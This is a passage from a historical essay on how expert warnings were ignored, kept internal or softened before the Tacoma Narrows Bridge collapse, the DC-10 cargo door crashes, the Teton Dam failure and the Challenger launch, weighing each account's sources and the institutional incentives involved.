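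Eldridge's own complaints, as WSDOT and STRUCTURE quote them, date from after the collapse and do not quite agree. Two days after the collapse, he told reporters that the people with the money had been "the whip-crackers on the entire project" and had made the state use an eastern firm's plans. At another time, according to Griggs's *Galloping Gertie, Part 2* in STRUCTURE, he said that the state had been assured that solid girders would work, that "with this assurance, we adopted the design", and that the federal agencies were not to blame. He could have both given way to the lenders and trusted the designers, but neither statement shows what he expected the wind to do. He evidently took his objections no further than his superiors, and he then supervised the construction.

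Lacey Murrow, who ran the highway department, had three engineers review the design. They reported on 31 August 1938 that they had not had time to check the stresses in the cables and trusses, but that "we have full confidence in Mr. Moisseiff". They foresaw that people without experience of suspension bridges might worry about the unprecedented width ratio, and wrote that it "should give no concern". They believed deflection theory had proved that the only limit on narrowness was how far the deck could swing sideways before it frightened drivers. They thought the span could safely be longer still. Because they were checking Moisseiff's design with his own theory, they could not find what the theory left out.

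Another reviewer was less comfortable with the design. STRUCTURE gives his name as T. L. Condon, while a student page from National History Day, an American schools competition, calls him Theodore Condron and says he rejected the design. In his own, milder words, he did not "pretend to be qualified" to check a long suspension bridge, and he judged this one "probably technically sound notwithstanding its narrowness". He still recommended that the state seriously consider widening the bridge before awarding the contract, but the state kept the width.

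Griggs reads this as an engineer giving Moisseiff the benefit of the doubt because of his standing. That is plausible, but the letter also reads like honest doubt from a man who noticed one strange number and knew the limits of his knowledge. He told people who could act, while a change was still fairly cheap, and he proposed a remedy, but his letter also gave them a reason to ignore it. The remedy might not have been enough, since engineers who have studied Eldridge's plan, which was almost as narrow, believe its deep trusses would have kept it standing.

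### The galloping

Workmen finished the steel floor in the first week of May 1940, and the deck began to rise and fall. RealClearHistory's *An Engineering 'Fail'* (2016) notes that in the summer of 1939 the engineers had heard rumours of similar small waves on the Bronx-Whitestone Bridge. Moisseiff assured the contractors that the movement was not a problem. After the opening, waves two or three feet high ran along the main span, sometimes for hours, in winds as light as three or four miles per hour, while stronger winds often had no effect. Drivers watched the car in front disappear into a trough and come up again. Some avoided the bridge, and others travelled a long way for the ride.

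David Glenn, the PWA's field engineer in Tacoma, sent his agency a report in July 1940 that warned of faults in the design, and he refused to recommend that it accept the bridge. The PWA and the state accepted it anyway. Of all the doubters, Glenn has the best claim to have acted on his doubts before the collapse, but he kept his warning internal. The public learned of it only on 11 January 1941, when the *Tacoma Times* ran the story, after PWA officials had said that they knew of no problem with the design. The PWA dismissed him two weeks later, as WSDOT recounts. He had kept his job for six months after the report, so the timing suggests that he lost it over the publicity. How much he foresaw is less clear, because "faults in design" could mean anything from an uncomfortable ride to a collapse.

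Eldridge, meanwhile, reassured the public. He told a newspaper that the bounce was not dangerous and did not affect the bridge's strength, although he admitted that the slender proportions, which he blamed on a shortage of funds, made it worse. As a state employee, he had obvious reasons to say this about a state toll bridge, but he may also have believed it. On the morning of the collapse he went out onto the heaving roadway, and a fellow engineer had to lead him off. Bridge officials were confident enough to consider cancelling the insurance to buy a cheaper policy. One insurance agent, Hallett French, was so sure the bridge would stand that he pocketed the $8,000 premium on an $800,000 policy, for which he went to prison. If Eldridge shared their confidence, he was not withholding a warning, whatever he had thought of the design two years earlier.

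The authority tried to reduce the motion. It fitted hydraulic buffers at the towers, tied the cables to the girders, and anchored the side spans with cables that snapped in the first windstorm. It hired Frederick Farquharson, an engineering professor at the University of Washington, who tested a 54-foot model. When the authority consulted Moisseiff, he replied that two of his other bridges moved in the same way, though less, and he apparently had no remedy to offer. Farquharson suspected that the flat sides of the girders were causing the motion. He proposed drilling holes in them or covering them with rounded steel to let the wind slip past, and in early November the authority ordered the steel.

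It did not arrive in time. On 7 November the wind reached 42 miles per hour, about a third of the speed the bridge should have withstood, and the deck was rising and falling 38 times a minute. Soon after ten in the morning, a band that clamped the north cable at mid-span slipped, and the motion changed to a slow, violent twist that tilted the roadway 45 degrees one way and then the other. By then officials had closed the bridge. A 600-foot length fell at 11:02, and the rest of the main span followed seven minutes later. The three people caught on the bridge crawled to safety, but a dog left in one of the cars died.

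### Dexter Smith's reported prediction

The most dramatic story about the doubters has the weakest support. In this story, an Oregon bridge engineer named Dexter Smith told a national engineering conference in the spring of 1940 that the bridge would collapse if a 40-mile-per-hour wind struck the girder at an angle of 35 degrees. The audience was supposedly stunned, then shouted at him to get out. *Blueprint of a disaster* (2026), a local history column in the Peninsula Daily News, repeats most of this as fact.

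The story comes from Charles Munson, Smith's student who later worked under him, and WSDOT presents it as Munson's recollection. WSDOT cites no conference programme, printed paper or newspaper report from 1940. Munson placed Moisseiff in the audience with Joseph Strauss, the chief engineer of the Golden Gate Bridge, but Strauss had died in 1938. The predicted wind speed is also suspiciously close to the one that brought the bridge down. Smith went on to design the replacement, and people could easily have embellished a story about him as they retold it. He may well have criticised the original design. But the scene Munson described would be the only known case at Tacoma of an expert's peers humiliating him for a warning, and one man's memory is not enough to establish that it happened.

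### Whether the deference was reasonable

In March 1941 a federal board of three engineers published *The Failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge*. Ammann, von Karman and Woodruff (1941) concluded that the bridge could safely resist the steady forces that designers usually considered, but that its extreme flexibility had made possible the oscillations that destroyed it. They wrote that nobody had realised the forces which had wrecked smaller and lighter bridges would affect one of this size. They found both federal agencies "entirely justified" in assuming from the consultants' experience and reputation that there could be no question about the design.

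Othmar Ammann was judging a fault that his own Bronx-Whitestone Bridge, designed with Moisseiff as his consultant, had in a milder form. He understood better than most how a good engineer could make the mistake, but he also had reason to be gentle about it. The board's finding is fair to the agencies in 1938, but it is harder to apply to the PWA in July 1940, when the agency's own engineer in Tacoma was questioning the design in writing.

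Officials had good reason to trust Moisseiff in 1938. He had worked on almost every major suspension bridge of the previous two decades, while Eldridge, according to Invention & Technology, was not considered one of the elite in suspension bridge design. The doubters thought the bridge too thin and too cheap, but they could not say how it would fail. The Golden Gate Bridge had also broken the old rules of proportion, so officials who rejected every bridge that broke them would have rejected it too.

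But Moisseiff's experience was with stiffer bridges, so it was a poor guide to how a deck this shallow and narrow would behave. This was also the first suspension bridge on which he was the principal designer. If nobody could calculate how wind would move such a deck, then neither could he, and his confidence on that question deserved no more weight than Eldridge's unease. The reviewers could see without a theory of aerodynamics that the proportions were far outside experience, but they explained it away. Engineers could also have tested a model instead of relying on calculation. Farquharson borrowed his methods from aircraft design, where engineers had worked them out in the late 1930s, and a model test before construction would surely have cost a small part of the $4 million that the cheaper design was meant to save.

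After May 1940 the argument for deferring to the designer was much weaker, because the bridge was visibly moving in a way he had not predicted and could not cure. The authority was right to order studies, but it could also have closed the bridge whenever the deck began to gallop. That would have required no theory of the motion and would have cost only some tolls.

The idea that peers had not caught up explains why the objections failed better than it explains anyone's silence. The historian David Billington found that suspension bridge engineers of the time barely recognised that wind could move a deck vertically, so the doubters had no informed audience. Yet Glenn objected, as did the state engineers if WSDOT's account is right. Condron comes closest to an expert who held back, but he said it was because he was not qualified, not because he feared going first, as the model of reputation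 would suggest. None of them is known to have warned the public before the bridge fell. For those on a government payroll, having to follow orders and risking their jobs is a plainer explanation. Eldridge said of the federal money that "we had to do as we were told", and Glenn lost his job within a fortnight of his report reaching the newspapers.

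## The DC-10 cargo door: a warning that stayed inside one company

Unlike the doubters at Tacoma, who could not say how the bridge would fail, Dan Applegate could describe step by step how a McDonnell Douglas DC-10 would crash. The DC-10, a three-engined airliner, had entered service in August 1971. Applegate was director of product engineering at Convair, the General Dynamics division that built the plane's fuselage and cargo doors as a subcontractor. In June 1972 he sent his superior the prediction in writing. Convair did not pass it on, and twenty months later 346 people died in a crash of the kind he had described.

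### How the door could look locked

The rear cargo door opened outwards, so air pressure inside the plane pushed it outwards and only its latches held it shut. A baggage handler pressed a switch, and an electric motor drove four hooked latches round rollers on the door sill. If the motor turned them far enough, pressure on the door could not push them back. The handler then pulled down an outside handle, which slid a locking pin behind each latch and closed a small vent door. If the latches had stopped short, the pins could not slide into place, so the handle should not have closed and the vent should have stayed open. The plane could not build up full pressure with the vent open, so a badly shut door would then do no harm.

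This safeguard relied on metal parts that could bend. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, watched tests at the Douglas factory in which a push of about 120 pounds closed the handle and the vent even though the pins were out of place. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations A-72-97 & 98* (1972), the push also bent a tube in the lock, and the end of the tube touched the switch for the cockpit warning light. The light went out, so the pilots, like the handler, had false assurance that the door was locked.

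As the plane climbed, the pressure on the half-closed latches passed through the linkage to two bolts that held the motor. According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report, American Airlines, Inc., McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10, N103AA, Near Windsor* (1973), a pressure difference of roughly 4.5 pounds per square inch was enough to shear both bolts, and the door flew off.

A plane can survive the loss of a cargo door, but the DC-10's cabin floor made the loss much more dangerous. The air in the hold escaped at once, while the cabin above was still at full pressure. According to *DC-10 Case*, an encyclopedia article on the plane's accidents, designers had made the floor strong enough for passengers and seats but not for that difference in pressure, because a stronger floor would have been too heavy to be economical. The floor also lacked vents large enough to let the cabin air through, so it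 collapsed into the hold. The cables that worked the rear engine and the control surfaces on the tail ran through the floor's beams.

McDonnell Douglas had seen a cargo door blow off during a pressure test on the ground in 1970. Time's *Debacle of the DC-10* reports that inspectors from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, knew about it and that the agency ordered a correction.

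### Windsor, 12 June 1972

On 12 June 1972, a handler in Detroit had trouble closing the rear cargo door of American Airlines Flight 96 and forced the handle shut with his knee. Three airlines had already reported that the door's latch motors were failing. Thirteen days before the flight, McDonnell Douglas had advised airlines to fit thicker wiring to the motors, giving flight delays as the reason. American had not yet changed the wiring and was not required to.

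About five minutes after take-off, at 11,750 feet near Windsor, Ontario, the door blew out. Part of the floor fell into the hold, jamming the rudder and breaking several control cables. The DC-10's lack of a manual backup for its hydraulic controls had worried Captain Bryce McCormick, and he had spent hours in a simulator learning to steer the plane with its engines, as Smithsonian magazine's *A Tale of Two DC-10s* recounts. He landed in Detroit, and all 67 people aboard survived, eleven with minor injuries.

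The FAA usually responds to a fault this serious with an airworthiness directive, a public order that has the force of law. Its western regional office had begun work on one when the agency's head, John Shaffer, took up the matter himself. He agreed with Jackson McGowen, the president of the Douglas division, that the company would deal with the door through service bulletins, which recommend changes to airlines but don't require them. People later called this a "gentleman's agreement". According to *DC-10 Case*, the FAA had a duty to promote the aviation industry as well as to keep it safe, and a directive would have given Lockheed an advantage over McDonnell Douglas when the market had room for only one of them alongside Boeing.

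Three bulletins dealt with the door, counting the one on wiring that predated the accident.

| Bulletin | Date | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 52-27 | 30 May 1972 | Thicker wiring for the latch motors |
| 52-35 | 19 June 1972 | A small window over one locking pin, with decals showing where the pin should be |
| 52-37 | 3 July 1972 | A metal support plate to stop anyone forcing the handle |

The window was an inch across and fogged easily. It was also 15 feet above the ground, as Design News' *Designed for Disaster* (2009) points out, so a handler might need a ladder, and a torch at night. The support plate was the better remedy because it did not depend on anyone looking, though none of the three remedies changed the floor. McDonnell Douglas issued the bulletin for the plate without the "alert" label it used for urgent safety matters.

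The NTSB wanted further changes, and on 23 June it adopted recommendations for a lock that could not appear closed when it wasn't, and for vents between the cabin and the hold. It published them on 6 July. Shaffer replied on 7 July that complete venting might not be feasible, but that the FAA would consider it.

### Applegate's memorandum

Applegate wrote his memorandum on 27 June, four days after the NTSB adopted its recommendations and nine days before it made them public. He addressed the memorandum to J. B. Hurt, who managed Convair's support programme for the DC-10.

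Applegate argued that the door's latching system had become steadily less safe since the programme began in 1968. The ground test of 1970 had shown that a sudden loss of pressure in the hold could cause catastrophic failure. In flight, the same accident would have left the pilots without the tail controls and the rear engine. A handler at Detroit had then forced a door shut, and the plane had nearly been lost. Applegate dismissed McDonnell Douglas's remedies as "Band-Aid" fixes.

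He thought it inevitable that cargo doors would come open at some point in the twenty or more years that DC-10s would fly. MiGFlug's *Turkish Airlines 981* quotes him as writing, "I would expect this to usually result in the loss of the airplane". That was a bold forecast in mid-1972, because the one airliner to lose its door in flight, Flight 96, had landed safely. But Flight 96 was lightly loaded, and its captain had practised controlling the plane with engine thrust, which few others had done.

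He thought even a perfect door would not be enough, because a bomb or a collision could also tear a hole in the hold and make the floor collapse in the same way. He wanted Convair to take the matter to McDonnell Douglas at once and press for design changes, above all to the floor.

Applegate stated all of this bluntly. *Design News* contrasts his wording with the usual engineering memo, in which data "would appear to indicate" something. But he described the danger partly in terms of money. He had become increasingly concerned about Convair's possible long-term liability, and he suspected that McDonnell Douglas was leaving Convair to take the blame if a plane crashed.

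### Why Convair did not pass it on

Convair's managers decided not to approach McDonnell Douglas. *DC-10 Case* attributes this to a "reliance clause" in the contract between the companies, which required Convair to raise any disagreement with the design philosophy during the design stage or pay for any changes that later proved necessary. By June 1972 DC-10s were coming off the production line, so an objection might have left Convair paying to refit them all.

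Such a clause is meant to stop a subcontractor from holding back an objection until changes are expensive and then charging for them. But engineers learn a great deal about a design from testing it and watching it in use. Applegate's two strongest pieces of evidence, the ground test and the Windsor accident, both came after the design stage, when the clause made it costly for Convair to act on them.

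Liability could also be a reason to speak, and Applegate used it as one. If Convair gave a warning, it risked a large bill straight away. A crash would bring a bill later, if at all, and McDonnell Douglas would presumably share it. Silence made financial sense only if a crash was unlikely or somebody else would pay for most of it. If Applegate was right about the next twenty years, Convair was putting off what was likely to be a larger cost.

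*Design News* instead attributes the managers' silence to a belief that it was not their place to tell McDonnell Douglas about the plane's shortcomings, because the manufacturer must already know about them. McDonnell Douglas largely did know, since it had lost a door in its own test and had shown in its own factory how to defeat the lock. The belief was also convenient for a company that might lose a fortune by speaking up, and the managers may have kept quiet for both reasons.

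A letter would have given McDonnell Douglas executives formal notice that the builder of the doors expected planes to be lost. They would have found that notice harder to ignore than their own test results, and harder to explain in court afterwards.

### Paris, 3 March 1974

Turkish Airlines Flight 981 left Orly airport for London with 346 people on board, many of whom had switched to it because of a strike at British Airways. At about 11,000 feet the rear cargo door came off. The floor collapsed, and two rows of seats fell out of the plane with the six passengers in them. The collapse was worse than at Windsor because the part of the floor that failed carried the extra load of occupied seats, where the Windsor plane had a galley area. The collapse cut all the cables to the elevators and the horizontal stabiliser, the surfaces that raise and lower the nose. The plane hit the forest of Ermenonville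 77 seconds after losing the door, and everyone on board died.

French investigators found that the support plate from bulletin 52-37 was missing. McDonnell Douglas still had the aircraft when the bulletin came out, and its records listed the plate as fitted, with three inspectors' signatures. John Brizendine, by then president of the Douglas division, admitted that the work had not been done and said that "we do not yet have an explanation", according to Time's *The Great DC-10 Mystery*. The investigators also found rough preparatory cuts on the lock tube, which showed that somebody had started the work.

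Other faults made the missing plate more dangerous. Badly adjusted locking pins stopped 1.6 millimetres short of the flanges they should have passed, and a badly adjusted switch turned off the cockpit warning light too soon. When investigators tested a door set up in the same way, the handle closed without unusual force. This is consistent with the account of the handler at Orly, who said he had noticed nothing wrong. He could not read the decals, which were in English and French, and nobody had taught him what the small window was for.

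On 6 March the FAA ordered airlines to carry out all three bulletins immediately (NTSB, 1974). The French commission recommended that regulators use binding directives whenever safety is at serious risk, "whatever the financial repercussions".

According to *Design News*, a directive in 1972 would probably have prevented the crash. The FAA is less sure, because an airline that checked the aircraft's records would have read that the modification was already in place. That objection is fair if the directive covered only the door bulletins, but much weaker if it also required the floor vents that Applegate and the NTSB both wanted, since those might have saved the plane whatever the state of its lock. The FAA eventually required stronger or better-vented floors in 1975, on the wide-bodied airliners of Boeing, Lockheed and Airbus as well as the DC-10.

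### Whether liability explains the silence

Applegate's memorandum is very strong evidence of what an expert believed because it is specific, private and dated before the disaster. It became public only through the lawsuits over the Paris crash, so similar memos about doors that never came open may still be in company files.

Convair had a chance to speak, since McDonnell Douglas was its customer and could have changed the plane. Its managers' beliefs are harder to establish than Applegate's. Neither *DC-10 Case* nor *Design News* describes anyone at Convair disputing his engineering, and a manager who thought he was wrong would have had a simpler reason to do nothing than a contract clause. If the managers did believe him, they kept quiet about a danger they recognized, and the contract explains their silence better than a fear of looking alarmist. No account of the decision mentions embarrassment.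 Convair also wasn't waiting for other experts to agree, because the NTSB was publicly asking for the same changes within ten days of the memo.

Applegate warned his superiors, but nothing on record explains why he went no further. He may have feared for his job, or felt that he had done his duty once they knew. When the NTSB published its recommendations, he may have thought that the right people now knew of the danger. After the crash he talked to the lawyers when he had to and made no public comment. The reliance clause therefore explains the company's silence but only suggests a reason for Applegate's.

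A public warning would probably have lost him his job, as the laws that now protect aviation workers who report safety problems did not yet exist. At 54, he might have struggled to find another, because only three American companies were building large airliners. His colleagues could also have blamed him for the cost if McDonnell Douglas had used his words to invoke the clause. A warning was less likely to harm his reputation for good judgment, because he could point to a ground test and a damaged aeroplane, and from 6 July a federal safety board shared his concern.

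Applegate had quieter options than the newspapers. He could have telephoned an engineer he knew at McDonnell Douglas, although this would have told the company little it did not know and might still have triggered the clause. The FAA's western office was more promising, since its staff had wanted a binding order and could have used a statement from the people who built the door. However, Shaffer had already overruled them once and might have done so again. The NTSB's investigators were collecting evidence on exactly this fault and would surely have listened, but the board could only recommend changes, and the FAA did not require the vents the board had asked for until after the Paris crash. To get past Shaffer, Applegate would probably have had to reach Congress, the airlines or the press, which would have been hard to do without Convair finding out.

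## Teton Dam: a warning rewritten before it was sent

Convair's managers kept Applegate's memorandum inside the company but didn't change its wording. Supervisors at the US Geological Survey had a warning about Idaho's Teton Dam rewritten before they sent it on. The geologists who wrote the warning were worried mainly about earthquakes. The dam failed in June 1976 without an earthquake, so it is hard to say what difference the rewriting made.

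### The dam and the geologists

The US Bureau of Reclamation, which builds dams and canals in the western states, designed Teton Dam to irrigate about 111,000 acres of farmland, generate electricity and control floods. The dam was an earth embankment 305 feet high and 3,100 feet long, across a canyon of the Teton River in eastern Idaho. Congress authorised it in 1964. None of the agency's dams had collapsed in its nearly seventy-five years, according to *Teton Basin Project* (Stene 1996), a history written for the Bureau. In *Planning for the Management of Technological Risk*, Schmidt (1988) recalls that federal engineers had long insisted that their dams were permanent and would not fail.

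The Bureau knew that the canyon walls were volcanic rock full of cracks, because when its engineers pumped water into test holes, the rock took in hundreds of gallons a minute. They planned to inject grout, a liquid cement, into a line of holes to form an underground barrier, or grout curtain. In September 1971 the anglers' group Trout Unlimited and other conservation organisations sued to stop the dam, partly because of the geology. Concern about earthquakes also prompted a review within the Department of the Interior, which oversees both the Bureau and the Survey, until Idaho's members of Congress pressed for an end to it. The contractor began clearing the site in February 1972.

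Geologists from the Survey, among them David Schleicher and Harold Prostka, were mapping the area at the time. They knew of five earthquakes within 30 miles of the site in the previous five years. They also thought the weight and pressure of the water in the reservoir could set off movement in the ground beneath it.

### From draft to letter

In December 1972 Schleicher wrote that if the dam failed, the water would make the flood of February 1962 "look like small potatoes". Since people could see such a flood coming, he added, the Survey might consider "a series of strategically placed motion-picture cameras to document the process". He presumably meant the cameras as a bitter joke, but the rest of the passage was serious. He thought failure, "seismic or other", was most likely when the water was highest.

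By January 1973 the geologists had written in a memo that "safety of Teton Dam project is of immediate concern", as Stene quotes it. The Survey's supervisors objected to the "emotion" in the warning, according to Ground Truth Alaska's *Big Dams & Bad Choices*, which summarizes the account in sociologist Charles Perrow's 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. They had it redrafted several times, until it conveyed no urgency and was perhaps not even clear. In the usual account, this took six months and the letter went to the Bureau in July 1973. An unsourced post on the blog heltaher, which compares the letter to "weak tea", dates it 3 April.

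These accounts describe the final letter without quoting it, so they show that its tone changed but not exactly which facts the editing removed. The most important unknown is whether the flood warning was cut along with the joke about the cameras. An editor could have removed the joke and still told the Bureau, in formal language, that a failure with the reservoir full would send a wall of water into the towns downstream.

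Stene, however, reports that the team sent the January memo, with its "immediate concern", to the Bureau. He may have mistaken an internal draft for a letter, or the Bureau may have received a frank memo in January and a milder official letter later. In the second case, the dam's builders had already read the strong version and carried on anyway, and the rewriting did much less harm than the usual account implies.

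The Bureau's only recorded reaction is a note in the margin, in which one of its geologists said he meant to prepare some "constructive criticism" of the Survey's text. By then the Bureau had spent about $4.6 million on a dam that eventually cost roughly $100 million.

### Reasons for the changes

The supervisors' objection to "emotion" is better evidence about motive than anything from Tacoma or Convair, because it comes from the people who made the decision and concerns the wording itself. It supports the idea that experts hold back for fear of looking alarmist, though here Schleicher had written bluntly and his superiors worried about how the warning would sound. They had an agency's reputation to protect and, like Morris's honest adviser, may have been saving its credibility for later. Climate researchers have argued over whether this kind of caution can lead a whole science to understate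 a danger.

Ordinary editing could explain some of the changes. A federal agency's letter represents more than one geologist's view, and five earthquakes in five years are weak evidence about a dam's future. A careful reviewer would have asked how strong the earthquakes were, how close the nearest fault was and how much shaking the embankment could stand, but those questions should make a warning more precise. If Ground Truth Alaska's summary is right, half a year of redrafting made this one vaguer, which is hard to explain by scientific caution.

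Courtesy between agencies is also a plausible reason for the rewriting, though the evidence is only circumstantial. The Survey was commenting on another agency's design, in that agency's own field, after construction had started. The supervisors may have hoped that a gentler letter would get a better hearing, but it didn't. The note about "constructive criticism" suggests that at least one person at the Bureau did not welcome the advice.

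The lawsuit may also have played a part. The first defendant was Rogers Morton, the Secretary of the Interior, who oversaw both agencies. The trial ran from 25 June to 2 July 1973, so if the letter went out in July, the supervisors were finishing it at about the time government lawyers were defending the dam in court. A memo in which the department's own geologists proposed filming the flood would have helped the plaintiffs. Neither Stene nor Ground Truth Alaska connects the trial with the rewriting, and the overlap may be a coincidence. Still, the lawsuit's influence would have to be ruled out before attributing the changes entirely to embarrassment.

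### The failure of 5 June 1976

The Bureau began filling the reservoir in October 1975. It normally limited the rise to one foot a day, which gives engineers time to notice and deal with problems. After a winter of heavy snow, the project engineer, Robert Robison, asked to double the rate, and he received permission on 23 March 1976. The main outlet, which the Bureau would have needed to lower the water quickly, was not yet in service. Readings from monitoring wells then suggested that groundwater was moving about 1,000 times faster than the Bureau had predicted. According to Ground Truth Alaska, 14 of the 17 monitors were working, and the Bureau concluded in a memo that the system was faulty.

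On 3 and 4 June workers found three small springs below the dam. The water was clear, and Robison later testified that such springs were normal for an earth dam. Between 7.30 and 8 on the morning of Saturday 5 June, a worker saw muddy water coming out of the rock on the right side of the canyon, which meant that the water was carrying soil. By ten o'clock, water was breaking out of the face of the dam and washing the embankment away faster than two bulldozers could refill the hole. Officials told the county sheriffs at 10.43 to prepare for flooding, and between 11 and 11.30 to evacuate people. The top of the dam fell in at 11.55, and two minutes later the reservoir broke through.

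The flood destroyed the village of Wilford, and at about one o'clock a 15-foot wave hit Sugar City. In Rexburg, the largest town in the flood's path, logs from a mill battered the buildings. Officials attributed eleven deaths to the disaster, including six drownings, two heart attacks and a suicide. *The Teton Dam Failure*, a paper on the warning and evacuation, cites figures of 771 homes destroyed and 3,002 damaged. The federal government eventually paid $322 million in claims, and some estimates put the total damage as high as $2 billion. The death toll would almost certainly have been much higher at night, when fewer people would have seen the mud or heard the order to leave.

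Soil had washed out from inside the dam, a process that engineers call internal erosion or piping. The watertight core was mostly fine, windblown silt, which moving water carries away easily. On each side of the canyon, builders had packed this silt into a deep, narrow trench cut into the cracked rock. The Independent Panel to Review Cause of Teton Dam Failure concluded in *Failure of Teton Dam* (1976) that water had eroded the core deep in the right-hand trench and carried the soil out through channels in and along the rock. As soil washed away, the water's path widened and the erosion sped up.

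The panel blamed the designers for failing to imagine how several unfavourable conditions might combine, and for building in too few defences. It considered the single line of grout holes a serious flaw. A second group, from federal agencies, also blamed the design and thought the erosion had probably started at cracks in the core. Gilbert Stamm, the head of the Bureau, told a Senate subcommittee in 1977 that the steep, narrow trench was the main contributor to the failure. He admitted that the Bureau had made the slopes steep because gentler ones would have cost more.

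### Whether the original wording would have helped

Much of the geologists' warning was about an earthquake that did not happen. Harold Arthur, the Bureau's director of design, told a House subcommittee in August 1976 that the site was favourable with respect to earthquakes. Instruments around the dam had recorded only the movement of the water breaking through, and the independent panel agreed with him. If the Survey had sent its strongest language about earthquakes in 1973, Arthur would probably have given the same answer, and he would have been right for the three years before the dam failed.

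Even so, concern about earthquakes might have led engineers to the real flaw. Shaking can crack the core of an earth dam, and a designer who took that possibility seriously would have had to ask what would happen to the silt once water got into a crack. The geologists may also have come closer to the cause than their emphasis on earthquakes suggests. According to Time's *Teton*, Robert Curry, a geology professor at the University of Montana, claimed that the Survey's document had noted softer ground on one side of the site. But Curry made the claim after the collapse, when softer ground would have seemed more significant than it did in 1973.

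Schleicher's sentence about the flood had more practical value because it did not depend on what caused the dam to fail. It was not an impressive prediction, since any large dam that fails when full will cause a large flood, and he gave no odds of failure. But a manager who kept that flood in mind would have had good reason to finish the main outlet before filling the reservoir and to refuse the request to fill it faster. The independent panel thought keeping to a fill rate of one foot a day, with instruments to measure water pressure below the core trench, might have given staff enough warning to lower the reservoir. It conceded that these steps might only have delayed the failure.

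The bigger obstacle was the Bureau, which had already explained away more direct evidence. While excavating the right side of the canyon, the contractor found caves, one of them 11 feet wide and 100 feet long. The Bureau left the largest ones unfilled because they lay beyond the area it had decided to grout. The House committee later thought that the caves should have made the Bureau doubt its ability to seal the rock. Arthur admitted at the hearings that the agency had never stopped building a dam once construction had begun. The subcommittee's chairman, Leo Ryan, called this the "momentum theory".

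A blunt public warning about leaks had also failed. Shirley Pytlak, a geologist who had worked for the Bureau, testified in the conservationists' lawsuit in 1973 that the dam might leak. When the subcommittee asked about her, Arthur replied that she had meant the reservoir would lose water, not that the dam would fail. The distinction was reasonable, since another of the Bureau's reservoirs had lost more than half its water through porous rock without the dam failing. At Teton, however, the cracks that let water out also let eroded soil escape.

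The Bureau's staff seem to have sincerely believed the dam was safe. Robison, the engineer who asked to fill the reservoir faster, lived below the dam in Rexburg, where his house was among those that flooded, so he almost certainly trusted it. A more emotional letter would have had to overcome that confidence, and it might have annoyed its readers, as the supervisors may have feared. A calculation of how the silt would behave beside an open crack would have been harder to dismiss, but the geologists' job was to map the region, not to design the dam.

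The site was not hopeless. The Army Corps of Engineers built Ririe Dam nearby in similar geology, and it has performed well, according to *Fontenelle Dam, Ririe Dam, and Teton Dam*, a comparison of the three. Teton needed a critic who could challenge the Bureau's design. GAO's *Actions Needed to Increase the Safety of Dams*, a report by Congress's audit office, found that nobody outside the Bureau had independently reviewed its design decisions. It also found that the Bureau had not heeded a lesson about filling reservoirs from its Fontenelle Dam in Wyoming, which had nearly failed in a similar way in 1965.

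In 1973 the original wording would probably have had its best chance in court. The conservationists argued, among other things, that the government had not properly assessed the dam's effects, and its environmental statement of barely 14 pages did not mention that the dam might collapse. A memo about that possibility from the government's own geologists would have been central to the case. The court had heard Pytlak and still ruled for the Bureau in January 1974, so it might have done the same with Schleicher's flood warning in evidence. But most of the embankment had not yet been built, and a judge had less reason than the Bureau to continue the project.

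## Challenger and Columbia: engineers who spoke up and engineers who stopped

Unlike the geologists at Teton, who worried about an earthquake that never came, the engineers who opposed the launch of the space shuttle Challenger correctly identified which part could fail and why. They explained this to NASA, the American space agency, about fifteen hours before the part failed. Challenger broke up 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, and all seven people aboard died. In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after an engineer who asked for pictures of its damaged wing was refused and stopped pursuing the request.

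### The seals and the cold

Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift the shuttle off the pad. Morton Thiokol built them in Utah and sent them to Florida by rail, in segments. At each joint between segments, a steel tongue fitted into a groove, and two rubber O-rings, each a quarter of an inch thick, kept burning gas from escaping. The second ring was there in case the first failed.

When the motor lit, gas pressure pushed the first ring into the gap and sealed it. The same pressure made the casing bulge, which bent the joint open. Roger Boisjoly, Thiokol's expert on the seals, was confident in the second ring only for the first 170 milliseconds, because after that the gap might be too wide for it. So the first ring had to seal quickly, but cold rubber is stiff and slow to change shape. Boisjoly compared using a cold ring to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

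Thiokol had measured the effect in June 1985. At 100°F a ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers ended the test. These figures come from "The Challenger Accident" (Dunar and Waring, 1999), a chapter in NASA's official history of the Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters.

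### Boisjoly's memorandum

The first engineers to warn about the joint worked for NASA. In January 1978 Leon Ray and John Miller of Marshall asked for a redesign to prevent gas leaks and "catastrophic failure", and a year later they called Thiokol's design "completely unacceptable". Thiokol disagreed, and Marshall's managers sided with the company, mainly because the joints had not leaked when Thiokol test-fired whole motors.

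By 1985 Thiokol's engineers were alarmed. In January a shuttle had flown with its O-rings at 53°F, the coldest yet, and come back with jet-black grease between the rings, a sign that hot gas had got past the first one. On a flight in April, gas destroyed a first ring and damaged the second. On 31 July Boisjoly wrote to Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, that the seal problem could lead to a "catastrophe of the highest order". He complained that the team working on the seals, which had five full-time engineers out of 2,500 at the company, had almost no support. Three weeks later his colleague Arnold Thompson wrote in a memo, reproduced by the Online Ethics Center, that the problem had become acute. In October the team's manager, Robert Ebeling, began a complaint about delays with the word "HELP!"

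Thiokol's contract gave it little reason to hurry a redesign. The sociologist Diane Vaughan found that the company could earn up to 14 per cent of the contract's value for saving money and delivering on time, but at most 1 per cent for its safety record. To be paid extra for a redesign, it would have had to admit that its design had failed. Convair faced a similar problem when it considered reporting the DC-10's faults.

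Like Applegate's warning, Boisjoly's stayed inside the company. Marshall officials said later that none of them had seen the engineers' memos, and what Thiokol told NASA was milder. In August 1985, Thiokol and Marshall briefed NASA headquarters with charts that called the lack of a good second seal "most critical" but concluded that it was safe to keep flying. According to Dunar and Waring, Marshall had evidently told Thiokol to delete a sentence saying that cold made the sealing problem worse. Ebeling recalled that he and his colleagues had discussed shipping no more motors until the joint was fixed. But when they briefed their managers and Marshall in mid-January 1986, they gave no hint that the joint was too dangerous to fly.

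### The night of 27 January

NASA called off a launch on 27 January because of crosswinds and rescheduled it for the next morning. Forecasters expected a hard frost overnight. A Marshall manager asked Thiokol whether the cold would matter, and Ebeling gathered his engineers, who were adamant that it would. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), usually called the Rogers Commission, reconstructed the next few hours from testimony.

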